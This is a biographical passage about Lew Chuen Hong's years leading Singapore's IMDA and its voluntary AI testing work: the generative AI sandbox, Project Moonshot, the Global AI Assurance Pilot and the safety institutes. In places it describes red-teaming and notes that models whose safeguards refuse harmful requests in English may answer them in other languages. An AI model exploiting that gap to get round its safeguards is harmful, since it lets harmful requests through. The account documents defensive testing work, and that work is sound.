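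MDDI cited the Foundation as an example when it paid tribute to Lew as a pioneer of AI governance. Five years earlier the same ministry, then called MCI, had described the framework developed under Tan as "a first of its kind globally", so it has praised two successive heads of the agency for pioneering work in the same field. Tan has the better claim to credit for the principles, but the move to testing happened under Lew, who was responsible for the staff and resources behind it and defended it in public. The public record doesn't show whether the idea of testing was his, Ong's or someone else's.

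## Generative AI, AI safety work and departure from IMDA

The AI Verify toolkit that IMDA launched in 2022 could not test chatbots. IMDA began to fill that gap in October 2023, two years before Lew Chuen Hong left as chief executive. By the time he left, it had produced a testing programme, a governance framework and a second toolkit for generative AI, all voluntary, and had run a voluntary trial with companies already using the technology.

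### The sandbox, the framework and Project Moonshot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox on 31 October 2023. A sandbox here is a programme in which companies try out a new technology with a regulator's support. In *Singapore*, the law firm Clyde & Co (2023) describes this one as a platform that developers "may use".

Companies in the sandbox worked from a shared catalogue of tests. The catalogue groups common testing tools by what they test for and how, and recommends a minimum set of tests, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches generative AI evaluation sandbox*. The first version, AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), was a discussion draft covering large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Without a common list, two developers could each say they had tested a model for bias but mean different things. Marketing-Interactive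 reported that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the model developers that joined, and that the bank OCBC and the telecoms company Singtel brought their own applications.

The governance framework came next. IMDA and the Foundation released a draft for international comment on 16 January 2024, and Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, announced the final version on 30 May. It has nine parts, which Civil Service College's *Governing AI* lists in full. Seven mainly concern what companies should do:

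- **Accountability:** divide responsibility among the companies involved according to how much each controls, as the lawyers Ravia and Hammer summarise it.
- **Data:** take care over the quality and sources of training data.
- **Trusted development and deployment:** follow good practice in building a system and be open about how it works.
- **Incident reporting:** have a way to report failures and learn from them.
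- **Testing and assurance:** let outsiders check the system.
- **Security:** protect it against attacks, including new kinds aimed at generative AI.
- **Content provenance:** tell users where content came from.

The other two parts are mostly work for governments and researchers. One is research on safety and on keeping AI in line with human intentions. The other is AI for the public good, which AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* describes as wider access, better use in public services, worker training and sustainable development of AI.

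Lew had picked out the same three issues, accountability, evaluation and training data, in his July 2023 speech. But he took them from IMDA's discussion paper, so their place in the framework does not show that he wrote any of it. The Civil Service College describes the guidelines as a "useful reference" for organisations that deploy generative AI. The older framework remains in use for other kinds of AI.

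Josephine Teo launched Project Moonshot a day after Heng's announcement. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, Teo (2024) called it a "minimum viable product", meaning an early version good enough for people to try. The open-source toolkit combines benchmarking and red-teaming. In benchmarking, a company runs a fixed set of prompts through its system and scores the answers, which lets it compare two models or two versions of the same one. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the system into doing something harmful, such as revealing private data. A company can test either a model or an application built on one, but must decide for itself what to fix.

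Teo also defended the lack of a general AI law. Much like IMDA's 2023 discussion paper, she argued that Singapore could update existing laws where necessary while it learned which safeguards worked. As an example, she cited the crime of threatening to release someone's intimate images, which Parliament had added to the Penal Code and which also covers deepfakes. She compared AI to the first mass-market cars, which people bought before anyone understood all the risks or how to reduce them.

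The comparison with cars is reasonable, but it also shows the drawback of waiting, because road users were exposed to those risks while governments learned. *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly objects that existing laws plus voluntary guidelines may not be enough for the riskier uses of AI.

In the same speech, Teo may have claimed too much for voluntary testing. She said X0PA.AI, a recruitment software company, used AI Verify to "ensure that their AI systems are free from bias". IMDA had said in its launch announcement that the tool could not guarantee this.

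According to IMDA's 2024/25 annual report, users had downloaded Project Moonshot over 30,000 times. Like the Foundation's membership figures, this number indicates interest but doesn't show that AI systems became safer, since one developer can download a toolkit several times without running a test.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The pilot produced better evidence because participants tested systems that organisations were already using. IMDA and the Foundation launched it in February 2025. Damazo-Santos (2025) reported in *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* that they paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations, from 10 industries, that had deployed generative AI. The pairs ran their tests in March and April, and the organisers published the lessons and 17 case studies on 29 May.

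The pilot tested each application rather than its underlying model, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. An application also includes the instructions a company gives the model, the documents the model can consult and the staff who act on its answers, so an application can be bad even if its model is good.

One participant, Changi General Hospital, had a summarising tool to support the analysis of colonoscopies. The organisers made it the highlight of the launch event, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Singapore Unveils Insights from world's first technical testing*. A general benchmark could show that the underlying model rarely produces toxic text and answers most medical questions correctly, but the hospital needs narrower information, such as whether a summary ever leaves out a finding that affects the patient's treatment. A tester would have to compare summaries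 with the original records, and a doctor would have to judge which omissions matter.

One of the main lessons was that the risks of generative AI often depend on the industry, use, language and organisation, TechNode Global reported, so the organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. They also found that people were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust," Shameek Kundu, then the Foundation's executive director, told The Straits Times.

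This limits what a general benchmark can do. In 2024 Teo had announced that the Foundation would develop one with MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group, to check language models for hateful, toxic and violent output, whatever their use. It is still a useful minimum, since few companies want a model that fails it. But a hospital or a bank would also need its own tests, which cost more and are harder to compare.

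The pilot was also limited by its reliance on volunteers, since companies with something to hide are less likely to take part. The organisers had some interest in finding that companies need expert testers, though the finding is plausible, because they wanted to build a market for outside testing. This is one of the aims in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* and related material. The pilot produced practical advice on how to test, but it was not designed to measure whether testing reduces harm.

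IMDA used the lessons to draft a Starter Kit, another set of voluntary guidelines, and asked for comments until 25 June 2025. The kit covers four common risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to make a system misbehave. Tan Kiat How, Lew's predecessor, announced the pilot's results and the kit, according to PR Newswire.

### The safety institute and work with other countries

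In her 2024 speech Teo also said that the government had designated Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI safety institute. Several governments were setting up such institutes to study the risks of advanced AI and ways to test for them. Singapore's institute researches AI testing and techniques for using data without exposing private information. Teo described it as a research body and did not mention any power to approve or block a model.

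Lew co-chaired the centre, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Lew Chuen Hong*, a biography for a summit in May 2025. This is his most specific formal link to AI safety research, though the biography does not describe what he did in the role. Singapore was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members work together on the science of testing.

Singapore's most distinctive contribution to this work was on language. Developers often design and check a model's safeguards mainly in English, and a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language. Singapore and Japan tested whether safeguards work in other languages and produced a joint report under the network, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit*. The Singapore government released the report in February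 2025, alongside the assurance pilot.

In November 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation, ran a related exercise that covered culture as well as language. They brought together over 350 people from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific to try to draw out cultural stereotypes from the language models Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, a model Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages. IMDA said it involved so many countries because no one party could test across so many languages and cultures alone.

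The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities was broader, and came from a 2025 meeting in Singapore. Over 100 AI specialists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, met to agree on which safety problems most needed research. They sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Participants came from both "the East and West", as IMDA put it, which matters because the United States and China lead in AI and compete over it. However, research topics are much easier to agree on than rules, and the document does not bind any government or company.

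IMDA then presented the Consensus to governments at its Asia Tech x Singapore summit, according to its *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (2025). On 28 May, Teo chaired a closed meeting there on the science of AI safety. In MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, she reported agreement on a "pressing need" to understand the technology and decide which risks to deal with first.

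### What Lew said about this work

Lew gave the summit's welcome address and interviewed Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* reports Mensch's views at length but none of Lew's.

Lew gave his fullest account of this work at the AI for Good conference in Geneva on 10 July 2025, in the discussion where he said that light-touch regulation takes heavy lifting. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he listed the Digital Trust Centre, the network of institutes and the Singapore Consensus as parts of a scientific approach to governance. He called the centre "our modest effort". He also said that IMDA's practical guidelines came from its sandbox and repeated trials with companies.

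Lew valued open-source tools such as Project Moonshot partly because other small countries could use them without building their own. Singapore led the AI working group of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and worked through a forum of 108 small states. It was leading work in SC 42, the international standards committee for AI, to turn testing methods into standards that companies could use. Lew did not want the world to split into separate systems of AI rules, which would be hard on a country too small to set the rules itself.

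Lew also worried that large technology companies were "hoovering up talent" with signing bonuses of tens of millions of dollars. He wanted some of those people to work in public service, because a government has to know how companies really use AI if it is to "look big tech eye to eye". Singapore's approach is weak here because voluntary testing needs many engineers and few lawyers, and the companies that the government wants to test can pay engineers far more.

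### How AI entered Lew's job description

Official descriptions of Lew and his agency gave AI more room over time.

| Document | Date | Roles listed for IMDA | Mention of AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI appointment notice | 15 June 2020 | None | Only among Tan Kiat How's achievements |
| ITU biography | Undated, while Lew was in office | Economic developer, regulator, social leveller | None |
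| Asia Tech x Singapore biography | For a summit in May 2025 | The same three, plus digital diplomat | "Trusted data and AI ecosystem" |
| MDDI farewell | 23 September 2025 | None | "Pioneering AI Governance" |
| Stanford HAI profile | Undated, after Lew left | The same four, plus policy maker | Data and AI governance, including the network of safety institutes |

Some of the changes are very small. The ITU biography describes the regulator's job as ensuring a "trusted data ecosystem", and the 2025 version adds "and AI".

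Lew became responsible for the Model AI Governance Framework on his first day as chief executive and privacy commissioner, although neither the appointment notice nor the ITU biography connected him with it. The table therefore does not show when he took on AI. IMDA's AI work did grow, but readers also became more interested in AI after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a biography for a technology summit or a university's AI institute will naturally stress it.

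The person or the employer usually supplies such texts, and these, like the defence ministry's tribute to Lew, mostly list what the organisation did. Denise Wong, his deputy at the PDPC, described overseeing data and AI governance policy as her own daily work in an interview with Roy Choudhury (*Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*). Both descriptions can be true, since Wong worked under Lew, but they show how easily several people can claim the same work.

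MDDI also wrote in its farewell notice that Lew "drove amendments" to the privacy law and that "this included pioneering AI Governance". Taken literally, this wrongly makes AI governance part of the amendments. In tributes quoted in the notice, IMDA's chairman, Russell Tham, praised Lew's "visionary leadership" and the ministry's permanent secretary, Joseph Leong, thanked him for transforming the agency, but neither mentioned AI.

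### Departure and IMDA since

Ng Cher Pong joined IMDA as chief executive-designate on 15 October 2025 and took over on 1 November. He had run the National Library Board since December 2019 and before that was the founding head of SkillsFuture Singapore, the state agency for adult training. MDDI gave no reason for the change and did not say where Lew was going.

Lew went into venture capital. His Stanford profile lists him as a partner at Granite Asia, an investment firm that manages more than $5 billion, but the firm's team page, *Invested for the journey*, gives his title as "Venture Partner". The firm uses the two titles for different people, so "Venture Partner" is probably more accurate. He is also a non-resident fellow at Stanford HAI. His remarks in Geneva appear to be his last detailed public statement on AI.

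IMDA has kept most of the AI programme from Lew's time. Project Moonshot is still its toolkit for generative AI, and Technology Magazine (2026) describes it as a way to help smaller companies that cannot afford their own safety teams and would otherwise rely on a vendor's assurances. IMDA has also continued its work on language. Its *Redefining AI safety* (2026) argues that many safety frameworks suit an earlier period of text-only models, English-language tests and mainly Western data.

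In July 2026 IMDA published guidelines for a standard information card to help consumers understand AI chatbots, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026). That month IMDA also began a three-year partnership with the IAPP, the privacy association, to train more people in AI governance and data protection (Singapore Business Review's *IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training* (2026)).

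The largest change concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. In 2026, IMDA issued a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the website *Singapore: The Improbable Nation* lists in its references. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* reports Teo's warning that agents may malfunction and that people may lose some oversight of them. An agent can send a payment or delete a file before anyone has read its output, so testing only its answers would miss much of the risk. IMDA's sessions at the 2026 ATxSummit therefore covered testing agents as well as models.

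Singapore still has no general AI law, as Lim How Khang, a law and computing academic, notes in *Assurance as Infrastructure*. Minister Josephine Teo said in her opening address at ATxSummit in May 2026 that approaches to governing AI were "far from settled", even as the stakes were rising (Teo, 2026).
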